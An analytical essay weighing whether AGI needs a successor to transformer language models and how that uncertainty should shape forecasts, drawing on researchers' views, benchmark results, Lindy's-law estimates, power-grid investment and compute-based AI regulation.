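Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect this student to have the better career. Sutskever argued that models are like the first student but with even more practice,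 so it is unsurprising that their skill at contests doesn't carry over to ordinary programming.

Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than current models, because people learn programming and algebra quickly even though their distant ancestors did neither. Evolution might explain why people learn some other skills quickly. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a teenager learning to drive starts with excellent vision.

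Sutskever did not reveal what he thinks that method is, but he discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function can provide feedback earlier, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks models could learn the same things without them, only more slowly. He admitted that a neuron may do more computation than researchers think, which could be an obstacle to matching people.

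Driving is a popular example of AI needing more experience than people to learn a skill. A writer for Transformer, a publication about AI, needed 50 supervised hours for a Florida licence (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, 2026). Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, as well as billions in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. But Waymo's total includes miles driven after the system became a competent driver, so it greatly overstates how much experience the system needed to get there.

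*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic. The believer says that counting the words language models are trained on exaggerates their inefficiency, because much of the web is irrelevant and predicting the next word is a poor way to teach useful work. The sceptic replies that a child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, whereas a model has to be trained on the idea many times, in many contexts, before it becomes part of how the model answers.

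The believer could add that a model can apply a new rule after reading it once, as long as the rule stays in its context. As Tworek observed, the model doesn't retain what it learns this way and is slow to learn anything lasting. Better continual learning might therefore also fix much of the inefficiency.

SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview and had no product. Sutskever argued that this was enough for research because rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers. He pointed out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors. Patel answered that other researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever clarified after the interview that scaling would keep improving models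 but that "something important" would still be missing.

### Predicting the physical world

In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton told Patel that language models have no world model. He argued that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that an unexpected event does not change them.

There is some evidence that predicting text can produce a model of a small world. As Patel's 2023 essay recounts, researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could reconstruct the position on the board from the network's internal workings. But a list of moves completely determines an Othello position, while a description of a kitchen leaves out nearly everything a robot would need to know. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that a system that only watches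 video can learn which events tend to follow others, but cannot test what its own actions cause.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, would change what models predict. A system that predicts every pixel of a video has to guess how each leaf on a tree will move, although this is both unpredictable and unimportant. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a compressed description instead:

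s_x = f(x)  s_y = g(y)  loss = |p(s_x, a) − s_y|

Here x is what the system has seen, and y is a hidden part of the scene or what comes next. The networks f and g turn x and y into lists of numbers, s_x and s_y. The predictor p estimates s_y from s_x and, if the system is acting, from its action a. During training, the networks can then learn to discard the leaves and keep the position of the tree.

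f and g could minimize this loss by giving the same list of numbers for every input, but the predictions would then be useless. Developers need extra measures to prevent this, such as making g a slowly changing copy of f.

The JEPA design also makes scaling laws harder to fit. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts a fixed text, so different models can be compared. A JEPA's loss measures distances between descriptions that the model itself produces, so a lower loss may only mean that the descriptions contain less information. Researchers therefore have to measure progress on separate tasks.

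Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the best-known demonstration. It has about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, the robot is given a picture of the goal. Starting from the robot's current view, the model predicts the results of many sequences of actions. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, then repeats the process. It could handle unfamiliar objects, but only in short tasks such as picking something up and putting it down. Results improved with more video and a larger model, but the V-JEPA 2 paper did not fit a scaling law. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is working on world models that could plan more generally.

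Sutton would begin with an agent that acts. He describes its life as an endless stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and its knowledge as predictions about that stream. The agent soon sees whether each prediction was right, so it can correct itself without anyone preparing data for it.

Sutton made this case again in the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, written with David Silver, a former student of his who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) studied a simpler case, programs trained by self-play at Connect Four and Pentago, and found that their playing strength followed power laws in network size and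 compute.

In all these cases, the programmers could supply exact rules. Sutton admits that real life is different, and told Sequoia that no system had yet learned a model of its world and then planned with it. But MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, did this for chess, Go and dozens of video games, and V-JEPA 2 also plans with a learned model. Javed made the narrower claim, which is easier to defend, that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself, such as treating a flight to another city as one step.

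### Reliable abstraction

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn rules less reliably than they appear to. In an early experiment, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. When he tested them on an odd number such as 1111, they tended to answer 1110, because the unit for the last digit had only been trained to output 0. A conventional program avoids this mistake because it stores the rule "output equals input", where the input is a variable that can stand for any number.

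Later models made similar mistakes. Patel's sceptic mentions that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but failed to identify her son when given her name. Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit facts and rules.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) shows how a neural network and a symbolic program can work together. The symbolic program derives everything that follows from the statement of a geometry problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, a small transformer adds a point or line, and the program continues. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on about 100 million artificial examples. It worked because geometry already has an exact formal language.

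Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because those fields already have rigorous abstractions. They would build similar structures for medicine or law, such as graphs that record how facts are related, and use them to generate training problems for small specialist language models. A coordinating model would pass each question to the right specialists. The plan is meant to improve ability without making models larger, so it relies on better training material instead of a scaling law. Somebody would have to construct the abstractions for each field, and methods that use more computation have often outperformed those that rely on this kind of labour.

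In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google solved Olympiad problems at a gold-medal level, working in ordinary language without a symbolic geometry program. Marcus responds to such successes by counting a language model that writes and runs code as a combination of neural and symbolic methods, and says the strong results of such models support his view. By that definition, he may well be right that AGI needs symbolic reasoning, but today's agents already have it.

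Anil sees a related limit in the transformer. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, up to about a hundred, before the model must produce a token, so the model can't do more computation for a harder step. Chains of reasoning get around this, since a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 100,000 layers in sequence. 机器之心 reports that Anil considers this a patch, because the model has to write out its reasoning one token at a time. His objection is about speed and cost, so a slow patch may still be good enough.

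Few of these proposals would abandon the transformer completely. V-JEPA 2 consists largely of transformers, AlphaGeometry includes one, and Sutton's training methods could apply to many kinds of neural network. The proposals would change what a model predicts, when it learns or what other software it works with. Developers would need new scaling laws, but much of the hardware, software and engineering experience could carry over.

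### Two readings of the bitter lesson

Sutton's essay found the same pattern across decades of AI research in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers built human knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helped for a while, but then a more general method that could use more computation outperformed those systems. Many advocates of scaling regard language models as the latest example, since one simple method turns almost any amount of computation into better performance.

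Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from human knowledge, and the internet is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

Developers hope that artificial data will make up for the shortage of text. Sutton calls this a big mistake, because the world is far more complex than any program that imitates it. Javed adds that people still have to decide which artificial data is good. One interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies had trained mostly in simulators, with great success. Javed replied that engineers must have corrected those simulators repeatedly after comparing them with real roads. He would like agents to learn from simulators too, but ones that the agents build and correct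 themselves.

Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that they could in principle, but that in practice researchers who start with human knowledge become attached to it and lose to those who don't.

There is a good mathematical reason to start with a language model. Reinforcement learning can only reward a success that actually occurs. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

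1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of producing at least one success to reward in 100 attempts. At a rate of one in a million, the chance is 0.01%. Pretraining raises the starting rate, and each improvement brings harder tasks within reach. Patel described this process in 2023, when his sceptic could still object that nobody had shown reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities. Reasoning models have since removed much of the basis for that objection. Sutton's objection still applies, because their reinforcement learning takes place before release, on tasks that people chose.

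### Tests built to expose the gaps

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and says it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

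Managing the model's short-term memory (its context) better raised the score from about two-thirds to nearly perfect without changing the model's parameters. This is the best evidence that memory and tools can substitute for continual learning, at least for a few hours in a small world.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had a similar history. When the benchmark appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 between the two results, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

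These results are evidence against the claim that transformers could never do such things. They don't settle whether current models lack something that AGI needs, partly because developers may train for the tests. Sutskever suspects that researchers take inspiration from benchmarks when they design reinforcement-learning tasks, because they want good scores at release. A high score would then reflect extensive practice on similar problems, like the first student's 10,000 hours. Keeping the test questions secret does not fully prevent this, since a developer can produce thousands of similar ones to train on.

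The tests, such as games and mathematics problems, also have clear outcomes, which many jobs lack. A manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was right, and may never know for certain. A more direct test of the missing abilities would be to give a system an unfamiliar job for several months, with no retraining by its developer, and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

### What researchers said in 2025

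Critics of scaling often cite a survey in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The survey accompanied the AAAI report, which 24 researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and published in March 2025. Of the 475 participants, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

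TechSpot is probably wrong to describe the result as the view of 76% of 475 researchers. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% is most likely a share of those who chose the AGI topic.

The respondents were also more sympathetic to symbolic methods than most people at the leading companies seem to be. AAAI reports that 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. They answered when reasoning models were only months old, and before the results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4.

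"Current AI approaches" is also ambiguous, since it could mean pretraining alone or include reinforcement learning, memory and tools. Sutskever and Hooker could both have answered "very unlikely", even though Hooker still expects a good deal from reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

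## How should forecasts change if AGI needs a new technology?

"AGI needs a new technology" and "AGI is far off" are separate claims. The second follows from the first only if the new technology would take a long time to find and scale up. A forecaster who is unsure whether today's technology is enough can make one forecast for each case and average them:

P = s·p1 + (1 − s)·p2

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AGI by some date is 60% if current technology can reach AGI and 30% if it can't. Someone who gives current technology a 50% chance of being able to reach AGI should then forecast a 45% chance of AGI by that date. A sceptic who gives it only a 20% chance should forecast 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%, or 36%. Someone certain that it can't should still forecast 30%.

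The forecasts are close because 30% is not much less than 60%. If p2 were 5%, they would be 32.5% and 16%. So anyone who concludes that AGI is far off has to argue that p2 is low, and a list of things language models do badly does little to show that it is.

If the date passes without AGI, Bayes' rule lowers s from 50% to 0.5 × 0.4/0.55, or 36%. Someone who began undecided would therefore still be unsure whether current technology will persist to AGI.

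### How long until a successor?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to estimate how long a new technology would take to arrive. He lists the landmarks that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chains of reasoning in 2024. He then asks which of these advances AGI will also build on. If LeCun is right, AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, so the missing advance is about as big as the transformer. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which may require an advance as big as deep learning itself.

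Alexander estimates when such an advance might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a technology will last about as long again as it has already lasted. By this rule, the transformer, which is nine years old, would last about nine more years, and deep learning, which is sixteen, about sixteen more.

His other figures follow from an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose we are looking at a technology of age T at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction of its life already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A successor arrives within t years if the whole life is no longer than T + t, which means that the fraction already past is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is

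1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Setting this to 25% gives t = T/3.

| Chance that a successor has arrived | For the transformer (T = 9) | For deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander emphasises the top row. People who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take about three to five years, so even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should allow a 25% chance that the next one arrives by around 2030. The bottom rows come from the same formula, so a sceptic could quote them just as fairly.

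"As long again" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the median wait, as in the table, or to the average wait. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), an astronomy paper about how long alien signals might last, uses the average and shows that lifetimes must then follow a steeper power law. If the average remaining life equals the age T, the chance of a successor within t years becomes 1 − (T/(T + t))². For the transformer, the 25% point falls to about 17 months and the median to 3.7 years. Alexander's figures match the median version, whose average wait is infinite.

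### Three weak points

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) showed that the rule Gott presented as almost universal holds only for someone who already expected half of the things that reach any given age to end before they double it. This expectation corresponds to a prior density proportional to one over the square of the total lifetime. Learning a thing's age only rules out shorter lifetimes, so the rest of the forecast depends on what the person already expected. Caves imagines meeting a woman at her 50th birthday party. Gott's rule gives her a one-in-three chance of living past 150, but anyone who knows how long people live would rule out lifetimes under 50 years and keep the rest of what they knew. Caves also considers an atom that decays at a known, constant rate, whose age has no bearing on how much longer it will last.

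AI forecasters have some limited evidence of how often major advances occur. The transformer appeared 20 years after the LSTM, which dates from 1997. If advances of that size come at random, on average once every 20 years, the chance of another within three years is 14% rather than 25%. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap before modern deep learning, and at that rate the chance of a comparable advance within five years is 11%. Each rate comes from a single gap, so it is hardly better supported than Lindy's law, but the differences show how much the answer depends on the prior.

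Alexander expects a shorter wait than Lindy's law implies, so he calls the law an upper bound. Ideas get harder to find, but a field usually gains enough researchers to compensate, and AI research has grown unusually fast. If the search is now five times as fast as it was between the LSTM and the transformer, the 14% becomes 53%. But nobody has measured how much extra researchers speed up the search for new paradigms, especially when most of them work on the existing one.

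A second weak point is that one advance may not be enough. Suppose AGI needs two advances as big as the transformer, and researchers look for both at the same time and independently. By Alexander's formula, the chance of having both within three years is 25% squared, or about 6%, and it takes nine years to reach 25%. If the search for the second can't begin until the first is found, and takes just as long, the chance reaches 25% after about 12 years.

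The transformer's successor might also not be the technology AGI needs. Lindy's law predicts only that something will replace the transformer, and a hybrid architecture could do that by being cheaper, even if it learned nothing after release. The formula gives a 36% chance that a successor arrives within five years. To justify the invented 30% for p2 over the same period, a forecaster would need to be 84% confident that a successor arriving in that time would also reach AGI before the five years were up.

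The third weak point is the claim that progress would continue from wherever language models stopped. Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while the leading companies try out proposals they already have. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the computers now exist. He also thinks these companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If so, nobody will have tested the proposals at full size by the time they are needed, and companies relying on small tests could choose the wrong one if the proposals have different scaling exponents.

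His claim is most believable for a new architecture that learns from the same text, since hybrid and recurrent models with billions of parameters already match transformers. The initial performance of a system that learns mainly from its own experience is harder to predict. Such a system might perform far worse than language models for years, then pass them quickly.

### A successor that arrives without warning

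Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AGI might behave, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He thinks there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across some 100 million similar units. He argues that the algorithm can't be very complicated because the genome is small, yet people have used it to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to it.

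Byrnes makes three guesses about the successor, all far from the usual ones:

- Training compute: about a thousandth of what the largest language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the successor would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100 processors at full speed would get through that in 23 days.
- Research: between zero and 30 person-years to go from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* assumed millions of person-years for the same step.
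- Calendar time: at most two years for that step, and possibly a single training run.

The last two guesses depend on his view that language models got their abilities by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but gives them no clear way past what people already know. He thinks a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the difficulty would come before it did anything impressive, and whatever brought it to human level would also take it past that level.

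A commenter on the essay objects that weaker versions of the new technology should come first. Early versions would be inefficient, so developers would run them on huge clusters, and they could combine them with language models or train them on human text. The commenter expects someone to use these early versions to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero-style systems needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled play to far beyond human level, and computers took years to pass through the human range at chess and Go.

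The commenter's case seems stronger, because a company that could get an early, wasteful version working would have good reason to pay for it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that someone could have made years before. But his scenario only requires such a leap to be possible, and the scaling record of language models doesn't rule it out. He points out that Kaplan and colleagues had already found different scaling curves for LSTMs and transformers.

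Byrnes says the new paradigm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, counting from mid-2025. He is more sceptical of language models than nearly anyone who bases forecasts on them, but he thinks it would be a mistake to rule out superintelligence by 2030. His view mainly means expecting less warning, because people watching benchmark trends would see steady progress in language models even if another technology was about to replace them.

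Genewein and colleagues think true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict. They were discussing the path from AGI to superintelligence, but their reasons apply equally before AGI. They don't conclude that forecasters should ignore such shifts. If they are right and AGI needs a new technology, forecasters should widen their range of dates, with more probability at both ends, and distrust any precise median, including one from Lindy's law.

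### Can AI shorten the search?

If AI systems speed up research, they might find the technology that replaces them sooner than people would. By 2026 there was plenty of evidence that AI systems help with research, but much less about which parts of it they help with.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, collected estimates of "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, for its August 2026 update. It cites a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because engineers who valued AI highly were less willing to take part. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, though employees of an AI company probably overestimate the uplift. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2.

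Coding is only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the speed. Alexander's formula gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years, and a 1.6-fold speed-up would shorten that period to just under two years.

The other half includes choosing what to try, and there is less evidence about that part. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research directions, on tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff found nothing useful among the evaluations that models designed for them.

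Byrnes used the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, as his example of a problem that may have an elegant solution and still go unsolved for a very long time. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved it, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. If the proof stands, it weakens Byrnes's prediction that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like a code editor or a search engine.

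It doesn't follow that they will find a new learning algorithm. A computer can check a proof line by line, but testing a new architecture requires training it, which may be very expensive, and the advantage may not show up in a small run. Genewein and colleagues cite systems such as AlphaEvolve, which has discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, but these also rely on scoring each attempt automatically. AI will probably speed up the search most where a cheap test exists.

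Faster research also raises p1, because the same help goes to people improving transformers, who are far more numerous. And if language models can't reach AGI because they can't form fundamentally new concepts, as Genewein suggests, they may be poor at inventing a technology that could.

### What published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project's forecasts rely on today's technology more openly than most. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute would be needed for an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The model has terms for slower growth in compute and for AI speeding up research, but none for a change of paradigm.

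The forecasters adjust for that using judgement. Eli Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes and missing factors, and put his 90th percentile at 2085. Kokotajlo doubted most claims about deep learning's limits, since it had overcome so many, but he thought continual learning and data efficiency were plausible exceptions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

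The August update added coding uplift and company revenue as further ways to anchor the model. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if today's uplift is 1.04, the lowest value he considers plausible, and autumn 2027 if it is 4.

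Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. That increase seems too large, because all three measure the same few language models, and all three trends would slow together if those models stalled. The agreement guards against errors in any one measure, but not against the possibility that today's technology stalls before AGI.

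| Forecast | Milestone | Value | Role of current technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Extends its trends |
| AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Extends its trends, then lowers the result by judgement |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Not specified |
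| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Not specified |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Not specified |

The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A METR report in November prompted another update. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the group now expects AI that can fully automate AI research sooner than he does. He puts the chance of that happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

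Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute ask people when AGI will arrive without asking how it will work. The institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Its median date of 2050 assumes that it does, so the panel's forecast implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, gave 2047. The institute's dates may differ from Metaculus's largely because its definition of AGI is demanding. The AI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation the definition covers.

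These numbers don't show what the forecasters think about transformers. An overall forecast of 45% could come from someone who holds the values at the start of this section. It could also come from someone who is 75% sure that current technology is enough for AGI, and who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the date if it is and no chance if a successor is needed. These two people should react very differently if language models stop improving. Forecasting organisations could find out what forecasters think by asking for p1 and p2 separately.

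### Power stations and chips

Some investors have to decide long before anyone knows whether AGI needs a new technology. Epoch AI, in a study with the American power industry's research institute EPRI, projected that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large power station produces about one gigawatt. The projection divides the growth in training compute, which is four- to fivefold a year, by the growth in the chips' energy efficiency and in the length of training runs. With mid-range values, power use rises 2.8-fold a year (4.5/(1.4 × 1.15)). Epoch AI also thought it plausible that all AI worldwide would need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, but it did not model whether anyone could supply that much.

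The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) warned in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that such expectations could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of unneeded construction. In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants. Credit-rating agencies warned in 2024 that data centres might again use much less electricity than announced, partly because of technical efficiency. Lovins wants developers to guarantee their payments for power with bonds or insurance, so that households don't pay for unused plants.

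Lovins could still be wrong even if a successor replaced the transformer. Epoch AI reports that AI's electricity use is split about equally between training, experiments and serving users, so training that used less electricity would remove only part of the demand. In Byrnes's scenario, where a single processor could run a human-level mind, a data centre with 100,000 processors would become far more valuable, and its owner would want to keep all of them running.

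The danger for an electricity supplier is a long gap between technologies, in which language models have stopped improving, revenue disappoints and no successor exists yet. Grid connections and power stations last for decades, so they could still be useful when a successor arrived, but chips go out of date within a few years. By Alexander's formula, a chip bought today and used for five years has a 64% chance of being retired before the transformer's successor appears.

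Whether chips bought later would suit the successor depends on what it is. Alexander assumes they would, and Byrnes expects the successor he envisions to train on ordinary graphics processors. A spiking or analog system might need different hardware, though it could use the same buildings and power lines. If the successor learned continually, each user's copy could end up with different parameters, and operators would then lose the energy savings from batching requests. Developers might avoid this by sharing most parameters across copies and letting only a small fraction vary.

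### Laws that count FLOP

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The successor technology Byrnes describes, trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, would be 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train it, and that knowing where all the giant data centres are would help governments only slightly. If the commenter who disagreed with him is right, the first dangerous version would need an enormous cluster and easily cross both thresholds. The laws would then cover that first version but become obsolete afterwards.

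Ordinary progress within the current paradigm also makes the thresholds less effective. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need 2 × 10^22 FLOP in less than six years. Legislators can lower a threshold to keep up with a steady trend, but not with a jump that nobody predicted.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities. That makes the law less dependent on one technology, but regulators then need tests that work on whatever technology comes next. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail a test for a dangerous skill on the day of its release and pick up the skill a month later.
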